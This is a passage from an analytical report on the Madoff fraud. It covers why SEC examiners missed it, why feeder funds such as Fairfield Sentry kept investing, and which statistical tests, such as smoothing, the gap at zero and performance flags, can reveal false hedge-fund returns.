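FTI compared trading records for 14 of the 44 stocks that the Kingate funds supposedly traded between 10 and 15 March 2005. It used all six Nasdaq-listed stocks and picked eight of the others at random. For every stock on every day, the two funds' statements showed between two and 12 times as much trading as Madoff's firm had reported to Nasdaq. In an honest firm, the funds' figures would be smaller than the reported total, which would also include market-making trades. Records from the clearing corporation showed a similar gap. The comparison covered only one feeder fund manager, and Madoff had admitted to about 15 such clients.

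These records left out trades in Europe, where Madoff told examiners he bought shares before the US market opened, so the SEC would have needed help from foreign regulators to be certain whether he had made them. But London's trading day added only about four hours to the US one, when few people traded American shares, and Madoff claimed to be trading hundreds of thousands of shares of each company. Treasury bills were harder to trace because banks in several countries could hold them. FTI couldn't test the options trades because it lacked complete data.

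Madoff's investors could not have made the same comparisons, because only regulators, Nasdaq and the clearing bodies could see the share records. Options prices were easier to check. *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, an e-mail that Markopolos sent to an SEC official and forwarded to Kotz in 2009, relays a story about an investor who asked Madoff for his trade tickets, found that none matched the published feed of options trades, and withdrew his money. Markopolos had heard the story from someone else, so it may be inaccurate.

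### Why the staff missed it

Inexperience was part of the problem. Neither examination team had a branch chief to supervise it or staff who specialised in checking investment returns and custody, although the SEC employed such specialists. But asking the DTC for a list of shares did not require an understanding of options.

The search for front-running did more damage. A front-runner has to make real trades, so the examiners studied the timing of Madoff's trades and assumed the trades were real. But that search can't explain why the Washington team never sent its letter, because the team needed the NASD's data to prove front-running too.

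Poor handling of complaints explains the delays and duplicated work. The examinations office had no formal procedure for tips, and the Washington team had not logged its examination in the tracking system. But Markopolos's 2005 submission reached investigators within weeks, and they discounted it.

Disbelief fits the evidence best. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Kotz told senators that junior and mid-level staff were "too trusting" and that many people "just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme". This would explain why staff who caught Madoff in contradictions kept asking him to resolve them. Kotz found no evidence of a corrupt motive. He looked at Eric Swanson, an SEC examinations official who later married Madoff's niece, and concluded that the relationship had not influenced the examinations.

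Kotz reviewed the SEC's work already knowing that Madoff was a fraud. The SEC receives hundreds of thousands of tips and complaints a year. Lori Richards, who had run the examinations office, told his investigators that it had few examiners for the number of firms and did not attempt comprehensive examinations. These are reasonable defences for missing a well-hidden fraud in a routine visit, but they are much weaker for 2006, when the SEC's investigators had a written accusation, a report of no options positions and the number of the account to check.

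### What the SEC changed

Kotz's office made 58 recommendations, according to International Business Times' *Madoff scandal prompts dozens of SEC reforms*, and 37 of them were for the examinations office. The most important would require examiners to verify a sample of trades or balances with outsiders, such as the DTC, whenever someone makes a specific allegation of fraud. Others set deadlines:

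- The office should assess a complaint within 30 days, or explain the delay to its director.
- If the complaint deserves an examination, that should begin within 60 days.
- The SEC's chairman should hear about any such examination still open after 180 days.

The examinations office should also give examiners direct access to trading databases, have a manager from outside the team review each plan, and have half its examination staff earn a professional qualification within three years. It should teach examiners what personal liability they face, if any, and support them when they contact a firm's clients. The office accepted all 37 recommendations, but the SEC Office of Inspector General complained that some of its replies were vague or depended on resources it might not get.

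The SEC had already begun some changes. More than 300 examination staff were training as certified fraud examiners, and the examination office had written standard letters asking custodians to confirm assets. In August 2009 the SEC announced an Office of Market Intelligence to collect and sort tips, and by January 2010 it had set up specialist enforcement units, as Hedgeweek reported. On the day Kotz testified, enforcement director Robert Khuzami and acting head of examinations John Walsh (2009) told the same Senate committee that the SEC was committed to "making every change necessary".

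InvestmentNews' *SEC exams of advisers get tougher and meaner* reported Walsh's later statement that examiners were contacting clients and custodians to check that assets existed, but allowed that some of the tough talk might be "regulatory bluster". The SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)* describes checks on custody and assets as a routine part of later examinations. These checks would probably have caught Madoff, because his clients' shares did not exist, but they protect only the clients of firms that the SEC examines. The SEC's investment adviser examiners never visited Madoff between his registration in 2006 and his arrest, and the inspector general followed up with a separate report on how the SEC chooses which advisers to examine.

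## Why did professional investors give Madoff their clients' money?

Much of the money Madoff managed came from firms whose job was to choose managers. He was managing $6 billion to $7 billion in 2001, most of it from three feeder funds, according to Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001), an article from the newsletter MAR/Hedge. These firms told their clients they had checked him, and they earned far more from his reported returns than he did.

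### How a feeder fund worked

Fairfield Greenwich, a New York firm, ran the largest feeder, Fairfield Sentry. An investor bought shares in Sentry as in any other hedge fund, and the fund passed the money to its account at Madoff's brokerage. Madoff's staff sent back the statements that Sentry's value depended on. Fairfield deducted its fees from the profit and reported the rest to the investor.

Madoff charged no management or performance fee. He took four cents a share on stock trades and $1 a contract on options, which brought in about $50 million a year on $9 billion to $15 billion under management, according to SEC staff notes (2006). The usual performance fee of 20% of profits would have brought in $200 million a year on $10 billion earning 10%. Sceptics asked in 2001 why he gave up the fees, and he answered, "We're perfectly happy making the commissions".

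The feeders, rather than Madoff, kept the performance fees. Jim Vos, founder of the investment adviser Aksia, says in McElhaney (2021), *There Was No Money Machine That Could Pay These Returns*, that the feeders had few costs, so they could afford "very big rebates" to the private banks and distributors who sold their funds. A banker who recommended a feeder could therefore earn money from Madoff's returns too.

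Other feeders worked in much the same way. FIM, a London firm, ran Kingate. Tremont, a New York group, had $3.3 billion with Madoff when his fraud collapsed, according to *Madoff fallout*, a Risk.net article. The financier J. Ezra Merkin ran Ascot Partners, which put nearly all of its money with Madoff.

### What Fairfield told its clients

Fairfield's website described its due diligence as "deeper and broader than a typical Fund of Funds" (Weber, 2008) and compared the process to buying a whole asset management company. Yet Fairfield's Sentry fund had more than 95% of its $7.2 billion with Madoff, according to CNNMoney's *Investment firm charged in Madoff case* (2009), so its investors depended on Fairfield's checks on one man.

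William Galvin, whose office regulates securities in Massachusetts, filed a complaint against Fairfield on 1 April 2009. He alleged a "profound disparity" between the checks it had promised and those it had made. The D&O Diary reported that he also cited the transcript of a phone call in which Madoff coached senior Fairfield officials on how to answer the SEC's questions. The call took place in December 2005, soon after Markopolos's longest submission reached the SEC's investigators.

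According to a news report that the SEC later published among its exhibits, Galvin also alleged that Fairfield's principals had discussed the risk that Madoff would "blow up" but hadn't told investors about it. The same report said Fairfield had put another $14.8 million into Madoff's business days before his arrest. That payment is consistent with Galvin's view that the firm was careless, but it also suggests that Fairfield didn't know the money was gone.

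Fairfield called the complaint "20-20 hindsight", as Workforce reported, and objected to the idea that anyone who knew Madoff's operations should have recognised a Ponzi scheme. The SEC also missed the fraud, so this is a fair defence against the charge that Fairfield missed it. But Fairfield knew at the time which checks it had made, so hindsight is a poor defence against the charge that it advertised checks it had not made.

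### What a hard question cost

Sentry charged 1% of assets a year plus 20% of gains, according to The Royal Gazette. If Madoff reported a 10% gain, Fairfield would collect $30 million on each $1 billion of clients' money: $10 million from the annual fee and $20 million from the gain. On $7.2 billion, that comes to $216 million a year.

News reports of Galvin's complaint disagree about how much Fairfield made. The Royal Gazette gives about $100 million a year in fees for 2006 to 2008, while the SEC's exhibit gives that sum as the earnings of one co-founder, Jeffrey Tucker. The Gazette's version seems more likely, because $100 million for Tucker alone would have been nearly half of all the fees the formula could produce.

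An informant told the SEC that Madoff apparently let no hedge fund send in an independent auditor, so a feeder that insisted on proof that the shares existed would have had to drop the demand or leave. If it left, it would have had to place the money with ordinary managers, who keep their own performance fees, and it might then have earned only its 1% fee, or $10 million a year on $1 billion.

The table compares the two choices over ten years. It assumes the fund stays at $1 billion, Madoff reports 10% every year, and any collapse happens at the end of a year, after which the feeder earns nothing.

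| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of collapse within ten years | Feeder's expected fees if it stays | Feeder's fees if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $300 million | $100 million |
| 10% | 65% | $195 million | $100 million |
| 20% | 89% | $134 million | $100 million |
| 30% | 97% | $97 million | $100 million |

Counting only fees, the feeder earns more by staying with Madoff than by leaving until the chance of collapse reaches about 29% a year. At that rate, its clients would almost certainly lose their money within ten years. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, the feeder's reputation and any money its partners had invested, all of which would make leaving more attractive. Even so, a feeder with ordinary doubts had a strong financial reason not to look into them.

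### Friends, status and other people's checks

Madoff's standing in the industry helped him win trust, including from people who earned no fees from him. His firm was one of the three largest market makers in Nasdaq shares, and he had chaired Nasdaq. His standing also helped him answer awkward questions. When MAR/Hedge asked why other firms couldn't match his results, he pointed to his firm's technology, its low trading costs and what it learned from the orders it handled each day.

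Madoff also seemed hard to invest with. One client told reporters that Madoff had been turning away potential business as recently as two months before his arrest, according to ABC News' *Mets Owner Among Hedge Fund Fraud Victims*. But he badly needed cash that autumn. Investors who feel lucky to get a place are less likely to ask about the auditor.

Many victims were Jewish people and organisations, including Yeshiva University and the women's charity Hadassah. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) cites a study of 367 Ponzi schemes in which shared religion was one of the links between fraudster and victims that the SEC mentioned most often. A friend or fellow trustee who recommends an investment is usually honest, but may never have checked it.

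Professionals also relied on each other to have checked Madoff. According to Opalesque, a finance professional in Geneva described distributors who would talk up a Madoff fund at a party and mention that Tremont had invested and "therefore had done all the necessary controls".

A long client list is much weaker evidence that a fund is honest than it seems if the clients relied on one another's checks. If ten investors each have a 30% chance of catching a fraud and they work independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one will catch it (1 − 0.7^10). If nine of them rely on the first, the chance is only 30%.

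### Suspecting the wrong crime

Some investors doubted Madoff's explanation but believed his returns. According to Aksia, the prevailing theory in 2007 was that the published details of the strategy were untrue but Madoff had "some consistent edge". In 2001, sceptics suggested that he topped up the funds with profits from market making and used the funds' cash to support that business. The SEC's informant thought Madoff was probably running a Ponzi scheme, but offered front-running as an alternative explanation.

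Front-running would have hurt the customers who sent orders to Madoff's brokerage and helped his advisory clients. An investor who suspected it could expect real profits until regulators caught Madoff, and perhaps frozen accounts and bad publicity afterwards. But the suspicion should have alarmed investors, because a man willing to cheat one set of customers might cheat another. It also gave them a reason to ignore evidence that his stated strategy was impossible, since they had already decided he was doing something else.

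### Those who looked more closely

The SEC's inspector general found that numerous private firms with no power to demand records had looked at Madoff and decided not to invest. According to his testimony in the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), they declined mainly because they did not believe that such a common strategy could produce such returns, and because they could find nobody who was trading options with Madoff.

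The internal e-mails that led to the SEC's 2005 examination came from Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm on Long Island, according to Newsday's *East Setauket firm triggered Madoff probe in 2004*. Renaissance had money with Madoff through another fund. In 2003 Nat Simons, who managed its Meritage fund, told colleagues that he could not work out Madoff's strategy and wanted to withdraw the money unless they settled his doubts quickly.

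Varma's *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies* reproduces part of Simons's reasoning. The investment had the best risk-adjusted return in the portfolio because its reported volatility was so low. Its average return over three years was 12.16%, which Simons did not find compelling if the true risk was higher than the volatility implied. A total loss would have erased 80% of that year's profits.

If his figure is right and safe government bills pay 4%, even an investor who is indifferent to risk should leave once the chance of losing everything exceeds about 7% a year (1 − 1.04/1.1216). But the feeder in the table would want to stay until the chance was four times higher.

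Simons's colleagues then collected published data and talked to people in the market. One of them worked out that Madoff could not be trading his options on an exchange, where the volume was too small, or privately, because no one could plausibly take the other side of such large trades. They also found his share prices too good for any legitimate trading method they knew. According to Hedgeye's *Read It And Weep*, their other warning signs were his secrecy, his auditor, his smooth returns and his odd fees.

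They still disagreed about what to do, because some were reassured that Madoff had survived an SEC investigation. Renaissance cut its investment in half and later withdrew the rest. It did not report him, and the SEC found the e-mails only while examining Renaissance.

Some of Aksia's clients held feeder funds, so in 2007 it went beyond public records and interviewed former Madoff traders, who said the firm's own trading was barely profitable. Vos concluded that the trading business was far too small to pay the feeders' returns, which undermined the theory that it was secretly subsidizing them. After Madoff rang to complain about the interviews, Aksia persuaded him to send his balance sheet.

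Aksia also hired a private investigator, who watched the auditor's office for three weeks and found only one active accountant. When Aksia telephoned the accountant, as any investor could have done, and pretended to be a prospective client, he hung up.

In August 2007, Aksia warned its clients of many red flags. In its report, Aksia listed four possibilities, from an honest business to a fraud, and asked how anyone could have fooled so many people, "including presumably the NASD and SEC". Vos said he needed solid facts to scare clients out of an investment that was earning them 12% a year.

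Peak Partners, a fund of funds in Geneva, also saw through Madoff. *Harry Markopolos submission to the SEC (November 7th 2005!)* (Knab, 2008) gives the firm's account of how one of its partners worked it out step by step. The account was published after the arrest, so it is weaker evidence than Aksia's report or the Renaissance e-mails, which were written while Madoff still looked successful.

### What feeders and banks paid

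Fairfield settled with Massachusetts in September 2009, less than 24 hours before its executives were due to testify in public. It agreed to repay the state's investors with interest and pay a $500,000 fine, as International Business Times' *Madoff feeder fund settles with Massachusetts* reported. The total was $8 million, about one month of the fees the Royal Gazette reported. Fairfield admitted no wrongdoing, and the state dropped its fraud charges, according to InvestmentNews' *Fairfield Greenwich to pay $8M to clients burned by Madoff scam*.

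The settlement did not establish what Fairfield knew. In Picard's separate lawsuit, his expert argued that documents Fairfield held showed that Madoff was making no trades. The opposing expert, Funkhouser, found Fairfield's actions "consistent with a good faith belief" that the trading was real, as quoted in the rebuttal report on the Madoff Trustee site.

Merkin, who ran Ascot, agreed in 2012 to pay $410 million to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general.

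Madoff's bank, JPMorgan Chase, paid the largest penalty. In January 2014 it agreed to forfeit $1.7 billion to settle criminal charges under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report suspicious activity. Prosecutors said JPMorgan had told British authorities in October 2008 that Madoff's returns looked too good to be true, but had not filed a report in the United States. They agreed to defer prosecution while the bank improved its controls.

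Picard had less success against the banks. He sued JPMorgan and others for allegedly helping the fraud, but a federal appeals court rejected those claims in 2013 because a trustee takes the place of the failed firm, and Madoff's firm could not sue others over its own fraud.

### Withdrawals from other advisers

The fraud also hurt advisers who had nothing to do with Madoff. Gurun and colleagues located 10,276 of his clients from a list in the bankruptcy court's records, then compared investment advisers with offices near those victims to advisers elsewhere, before and after the arrest. Their sample covered 3,951 advisers from 2006 to 2010, excluding 2008 and every firm that had allegedly invested with Madoff.

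In simplified form, they estimated:

log(assets) = adviser's usual level + state's trend that year + β × (after the arrest × victims nearby)

The first term allows for permanent differences between advisers, and the second for local events such as a recession in one state. β measures the extra change near victims. After also controlling for clients' age, income and wealth, advisers whose offices averaged at least one victim in their postal areas lost about 6.7% of their assets relative to the others.

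Gurun and colleagues estimated that clients withdrew about $363 billion extra across all advisers, and that the victims' own losses could explain less than 5% of this. At least 27% of the money went into banks. Deposits rose by about 4% in postal areas where victims lived, though the effect faded within roughly ten miles. Advisers with clients in the worst-affected regions were over 40% more likely to close.

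The 6.7% estimate is fairly convincing. The two groups of advisers had followed similar paths before the arrest, and the gap remained when the researchers matched advisers with similar clients. Both findings count against the most obvious other explanation, that Madoff's clients reacted differently to the financial crisis because they were older and richer than average. The $363 billion figure is less certain because it extends the estimate to the whole industry.

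The losses were largest at advisers that, like Madoff's firm, ran pooled funds and offered no financial planning. Advisers that offered planning kept more of their clients, even though planning doesn't show that the clients' assets exist.

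## Can false returns be detected from the numbers alone?

Few people could see the depository's records, but any prospective investor in Fairfield Sentry could read its monthly returns. The fund reported a gain in 198 of the 215 months from December 1990 to October 2008, and its worst month was a loss of 0.64%, according to Sherwood News' *Madoff's marvellous returns*. Those figures look odd on their own, and much worse when compared with what Madoff's stated strategy would have earned, which anyone can estimate from published prices.

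### Rebuilding the strategy

Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, made this estimate for all 215 months. Their hypothetical investor buys the S&P 500 index, buys a one-month put option with a strike 5% below the index and sells a one-month call option with a strike 5% above it. At the end of each month, the investor settles the options, reinvests all the money in the index and repeats the option trades. Bernard and Boyle priced the options with the Black-Scholes formula, which values an option from the price of the asset, the strike, the time left, the interest rate and the expected volatility. They used the VIX, an index of the volatility that options prices imply, for the expected volatility.

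| December 1990 to October 2008 | Average return a year | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
| Rebuilt strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.66 |
| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% | about 0.35 |

Madoff's average return was quite believable, and the rebuilt strategy even beat it. But the rebuilt strategy was more than four times as volatile.

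The rebuilt figures also overstate the strategy's performance. Investors pay more for puts, which protect against a fall, and less for calls than a single volatility figure implies. When Bernard and Boyle used implied volatilities from real options prices, averaging 20.34% for the puts and 14.92% for the calls, the strategy's return fell by about five percentage points a year. That would leave a Sharpe ratio of roughly 0.2.

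Madoff's returns also barely moved with the market. Bernard and Boyle calculated that, under typical assumptions about volatility and interest rates, a collar with strikes equally far above and below the index should have a correlation of at least 0.73 with the index. Fairfield's correlation was 0.3. Its beta was 0.06, meaning it tended to move by about 0.06% when the market moved by 1%.

They called the returns "theoretically impossible". This is slightly too strong, because their model investor is always in the market, while Madoff claimed to move in and out. If a fund is in the market at random for a fraction p of the time, its correlation with the market is multiplied by roughly √p. Cutting the correlation from 0.73 to 0.3 requires p of about 0.17, or two months a year. Fairfield would then have had to earn its entire advantage over Treasury bills, about six points a year, in those two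 months, but it reported gains in nearly every month.

The timing explanation also appears in Markopolos's March 2001 submission, one of the exhibits published by the SEC (2001). It includes an investor's claim that Madoff had moved entirely into cash in December 1999, ahead of a fall in the market. The record Markopolos attached shows a gain of 2.72% for January 2000, when the S&P 500 lost 5.09%. Treasury bills paid about 0.5% a month, so a fund still in cash could not have earned 2.72%, and a fund back in the market would probably have lost money.

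Stock-picking could in principle have made up the difference. Bernard and Boyle cite a calculation by Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang that Madoff's shares would have had to beat the index by 8.5% a year, even before allowing for the real price of puts. Bernard and Boyle point out that someone who could pick shares that well would not have needed to buy so much protection.

Real funds that used collars provided a simpler comparison. The mutual fund Gateway had run a similar strategy since 1978, and Institutional Investor noted in 2001 that its returns were lower and far more volatile than Madoff's. Forray (2009), in *The Rat Without a Tail*, compared Fairfield with another fund that used collars, which she did not name. That fund had a beta of 0.42 and earned 0.65% a month on average, compared with 0.85% for the S&P 100. Madoff reported 0.90%, so his clients seemed to have been protected against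 losses and still earned more than the index.

Forray, an actuary, also estimated what the insurance should have cost. Fairfield's pattern of returns implied that the puts had strike prices about 0.5% below the index and the calls 2% to 3% above it. Those options would have lowered the average return by about half a percentage point a month, to about 0.35%, close to what Treasury bills paid.

### Too few options

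Markopolos also made an argument that didn't depend on the returns. Madoff's collar needed options covering the full value of the shares, so the number of options in existence limited how much money he could manage this way.

On 2 May 2000 investors held 102,745 call contracts and 122,731 put contracts on the S&P 100 on the Chicago exchange. Each contract covered shares worth 100 times the index, which stood at 776.75, so the calls covered about $8.0 billion of shares and the puts about $9.5 billion. Markopolos estimated that Madoff's strategy held between $3 billion and somewhat more than $7 billion.

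| Money in the strategy | Contracts of each kind needed | Share of all calls | Share of all puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 38,600 | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion | 90,100 | 88% | 73% |

Even at the low end, Madoff would have held over a third of the calls, and Markopolos wrote that market makers would have "squashed" anyone that large "like a bug". But Madoff could have bought options privately from banks, and the exchange's figures would not include those. Like the staff at Renaissance, Markopolos doubted that the private market was big enough, according to *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*, an article in Risk.net.

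Markopolos used similar arithmetic on the front-running theory. A trader who buys just above a customer's $50 bid can sell to that customer if the share falls. This is like owning an option for a few minutes, so he priced it as one. He valued 15 minutes of such knowledge at about 12 cents on a $46 share, or 0.26%. To earn 15% a year from this alone, Madoff would have had to make the full 0.26% on his whole portfolio nearly 60 times a year.

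These arguments are strong because Madoff described his strategy. If a manager calls a strategy only "proprietary", an outsider can't rebuild it or count its options. For most funds, outsiders have to look for patterns in the returns.

### Smoothing

A manager can make a fund look safer by spreading a month's gain or loss over several months. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT who also ran a hedge fund, studied this with Mila Getmansky and Igor Makarov after noticing how often one good month followed another, as Institutional Investor's *Is your hedge fund manager too smooth?* reported. In their model, each reported return is a weighted average of the true returns in this month and previous ones. With two earlier months:

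reported return(t) = w₀ × true(t) + w₁ × true(t−1) + w₂ × true(t−2), where w₀ + w₁ + w₂ = 1

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a true loss of 10% in one month shows up as losses of 5%, 3% and 2% over three months. The average return stays the same, because the whole loss is reported eventually. If true returns in different months are unrelated, the volatility changes as follows:

reported volatility = true volatility × √(w₀² + w₁² + w₂²) = true volatility × √0.38

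The reported volatility is about 62% of the true figure. Since the average return is unchanged, the Sharpe ratio rises by a factor of 1/0.62, or about 1.6. A fund with a true ratio of 0.6 would report nearly 1.

Smoothing creates serial correlation, which is the correlation between one month's return and the next. With these weights it would be (w₀w₁ + w₁w₂) / 0.38, or about 0.55, whereas a fund trading large stocks should have a correlation near zero. The standard error of the estimate is about 1/√n with n months of data, which is 0.13 after five years and 0.29 after one. A correlation of 0.55 would therefore stand out clearly after five years but be borderline after one.

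Honest funds can also have serially correlated returns. A fund that owns private loans may have to value them from old trades or appraisals, which lag behind the market and smooth the returns. A stricter version of the test checks whether returns are more strongly correlated after bad months than after good ones, as they will be if a manager reports gains at once and spreads out losses. Vanderbilt University's *how to catch a hedge fund cheater* (2011) lists this pattern as a sign that the manager may be delaying bad news to win investors. But it isn't proof, because hard-to-sell assets often trade even less when prices fall, so losses can show up in reported returns later than gains do.

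Neither version would necessarily catch a manager who invents each month's return separately, because there is no true return to spread out and the serial correlation can easily be zero.

### Missing small losses

A manager whose fund has lost 0.1% in a month may be tempted to raise the value of a holding slightly and report a small gain. If many managers do this, there will be too few returns just below zero and too many just above. To test for such a gap, researchers fit a smooth curve to the distribution of returns and compare the number in a narrow band with the number that the curve predicts. If there are N returns and the curve places a share p of them in the band, then:

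z = (actual count − Np) / √(Np(1 − p))

Suppose there are 10,000 returns and the curve puts 5% of them, or 500, just below zero. If there are only 430 such small losses, z is −3.2, and a shortfall that large would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, found a large gap of this kind in the pooled returns of hedge funds of all ages, both operating and closed. The gap was absent in the three months before an audit, which suggests that managers were adjusting values and not just avoiding losses skilfully. About 10% of the firms studied had distorted returns, according to InvestmentNews' *Hedge fund fudging scrutinized*.

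Jorion and Schwarz (2014), in *Are hedge fund managers systematically misreporting?*, offered an innocent explanation for the gap between the numbers of small gains and small losses. Funds report returns after fees, and the performance fee applies only to gains. A 20% fee turns gains between 0% and 1% into gains between 0% and 0.8% and leaves losses unchanged. The same number of months then falls in a narrower band, which makes small gains 25% more concentrated (1/0.8 = 1.25) and creates the gap even if every manager is honest.

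Jorion and Schwarz found no gap at zero in the returns of funds that charged no performance fee, but one appeared when they deducted a hypothetical fee. When they added the fees back for funds that did charge them, the gap disappeared in funds that bet on and against shares, which are easy to price, but only shrank in funds with less liquid holdings. They attributed the remaining gap largely to the holdings, because mutual funds that own assets other than shares have a similar gap even though their managers cannot manipulate the prices. *Discontinuities in Returns* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from regulatory data that separate changes in value from cash income. The changes in value had no gap at zero, but adding income created one by lifting some funds with small losses above zero.

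Still, there is evidence that some of the gap comes from misreporting. *The Valuation of Hedge Funds' Equity Positions* (Cici, Kempf and Puetz, 2010) compared the values that advisers reported for their shares with public closing prices. About 7% of positions did not match, and the differences were economically significant for about a quarter of advisers. Those advisers also had a larger gap at zero and smoother returns. Honigsberg (2019) used the gap as one of two measures of misreporting and found that misreporting fell at hedge funds after new rules made them disclose more about their governance. Disclosure doesn't change how fees work, so fees alone would not explain the fall. Together these studies suggest that the gap is evidence of misreporting among hedge funds as a group, but only weak evidence against any one of them.

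Madoff's shortage of losses was less extreme than it seems. A normal distribution (the bell curve) with Fairfield's monthly average of 0.84% and standard deviation of 0.71% would produce about 25 losses in 215 months, the worst around −1.1%. Fairfield had 17 months without a gain, and the chance of so few is roughly one in 20. Such a high average return with so little variation was much harder to explain.

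Riskdata, a software firm, used a related measure called the bias ratio. It is the number of returns between zero and one standard deviation above zero, divided by one more than the number within one standard deviation below zero. According to the Risk.net article, Fairfield scored between six and seven, while most funds of the same type scored no more than three. But a fund with normally distributed returns and Fairfield's average return and volatility would score just under three, so a high score partly reflects a high Sharpe ratio, which an honest manager can have.

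### December gains and changed histories

Managers usually collect performance fees on calendar-year results, so they have a reason to inflate December returns. A manager can hold back some gains during the year and report them at the end, or mark up holdings in December, which lowers January's return. Agarwal, Daniel and Naik found that hedge funds have disproportionately high returns in December, and more so where fees give stronger incentives and holdings are easier to misprice, according to a paper on SEC registration by the finance researchers Dimmock and Gerken.

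This test works poorly on one fund. The test statistic is:

t = (average December − average of other months) / (s × √(1/D + 1/M))

Here s is the standard deviation of monthly returns, D the number of Decembers and M the number of other months. For a fund with five years of data and a standard deviation of 2%, the denominator is 0.93%. If the fund's average return is one percentage point higher in December than in other months, t is only about 1.1, which could easily be luck. The pattern only becomes clear across many funds.

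Managers report to commercial hedge fund databases voluntarily, and they can also change old returns there. An investor who saves every monthly report can check for this by subtracting each old figure from the new one. Honest corrections should go in both directions, because typing errors and late valuations do. If upward and downward corrections are equally likely, the chance that ten honest corrections would all be upward is 1 in 1,024. A suspicious result is harder to explain away than one from the other tests, but this test cannot detect a manager who invents returns and never changes them.

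### How often the flags are right

Bollen and Pool (2012), in *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud*, tested a range of these warning signs, which they called performance flags, against known cases. They included smoothing, the gap at zero, and returns unrelated to any standard benchmark. Other flags picked up numbers that a person might have made up, such as too many returns of exactly zero or the same return repeated too often. One looked at the final digits. In genuine returns, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about equally often, and the test adds up the differences:

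χ² = Σ (actual count of digit − n/10)² / (n/10)

With n returns, a total above 16.9 occurs by chance about 5% of the time.

A fund triggered the flag for too few losses if its number of losing months had less than a 10% probability, according to Bilney (2013), who summarised the paper for the CFA Institute. If 10% of honest funds triggered each of ten independent flags, 65% would trigger at least one (1 − 0.9^10). Bollen and Pool therefore combined the flags into one score.

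*Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (Luce, 2010) describes a sample of 8,770 funds from 1994 to 2008, of which 195 had faced SEC action or investor lawsuits. Among funds charged with reporting violations, 51% had returns unrelated to any benchmark, compared with 23% of clean funds. Almost half of the charged funds had a combined score higher than 90% of the clean funds.

The last column of the table estimates how many of the flagged funds would be violators. The estimate is too high because it is based on all 195 accused funds, including some charged with trading offences such as insider dealing.

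| Test | Violators flagged | Clean funds flagged | Violators among all flagged funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns unrelated to any benchmark | 51% | 23% | 99 of 2,072 (5%) |
| Combined score above the 90th percentile of clean funds | almost 50% | 10% | about 98 of 955 (10%) |

About nine in ten funds that the better test flagged had no charge against them. Some were probably frauds that nobody had caught. But regulators may have been more likely to catch frauds with strange returns, which would make the flags seem more accurate than they are.

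A 10% success rate is far too low to justify accusing anyone, but it is useful for deciding which funds to examine, because an examiner who picked funds at random would find a violator about 2% of the time. Bollen compared the method to how the US tax authority picks tax returns to audit.

The SEC's screen for unusually good performance flagged ThinkStrategy, a firm that managed about $520 million at its peak in 2008 and had, the SEC alleged, grossly inflated one fund's returns. But examiners had to investigate further to find the problems, according to *What's an Honest Hedge Fund Manager to do if Aberrational Performance*, an article by the accounting firm Marcum. Riskdata's screen marked 20 of 2,281 funds as suspicious, and six of these were Madoff's fund and its feeders. That is impressive for a simple ratio, but Riskdata sells the software and reported the result after Madoff's arrest,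 and nobody knows how many of the other 14 funds were honest.

People can also ignore a correct warning. A Japanese industry newsletter called the returns of AIJ Investment Advisors "unnaturally stable" in 2009, three years before the scandal broke, according to Vanderbilt University's *do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012).

Information about the firm may be at least as useful as its returns. In *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, Dimmock and Gerken (2012) used the disclosures that advisers file with the SEC, including past violations, conflicts of interest and who monitors the firm. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of fraud cases and over 40% of the money lost. In a follow-up, Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) found that these disclosures predict fraud by rogue employees better than firm-wide fraud such as Madoff's.

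### Skill or luck

Even when returns are real, a short record says little about skill. Over T years, the average return has a standard error of σ/√T, where σ is the annual volatility. The t-statistic is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by this error, which simplifies to:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers usually treat a t-statistic of about 2 as evidence that a result isn't luck. A manager with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach it, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years. Over the 1.27-year track record that investors in the AIMA and Marex survey wanted, about 13% of managers with no skill would have a Sharpe ratio of 1 or more.

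The problem gets worse when someone picks the best of many records. If no manager has any skill, one-year Sharpe ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The table shows the ratio to expect from the luckiest manager.

| Number of records without skill | Best one-year Sharpe ratio | Best five-year Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
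| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

By luck alone, the best of 1,000 records will have a one-year ratio of about 3.2, higher than Fairfield's 2.47 over 18 years. To keep the risk of being fooled at 5%, an investor choosing the best of 1,000 should require a t-statistic of about 3.9 instead of 2. But the investor can set that threshold only by knowing how many records there were. A manager who has tested 1,000 trading rules on old prices can show investors only the best one, and they cannot tell from its returns that the other 999 were tested.

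With data on the whole industry, researchers can test whether luck explains the best records. Kosowski, Naik and Teo (2005), in *Do Hedge Funds Deliver Alpha?*, used a bootstrap, which simulates many possible histories by drawing at random from real data, to estimate how well the best funds would do by luck. They concluded that luck could not explain the top funds' results, and that good performance tended to last into the next year. Bollen, Joenväärä and Kauppila (2024), in *Decreasing Returns to Scale has Eroded Hedge Fund Performance Persistence*, replicated the persistence result and found that it still held in more recent data. But the effect was much weaker for investors limited to what they could have known at the time, and it appeared with only one method of measuring skill. A good record therefore still seems to help predict future performance, though less than it used to.

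### A believable invention

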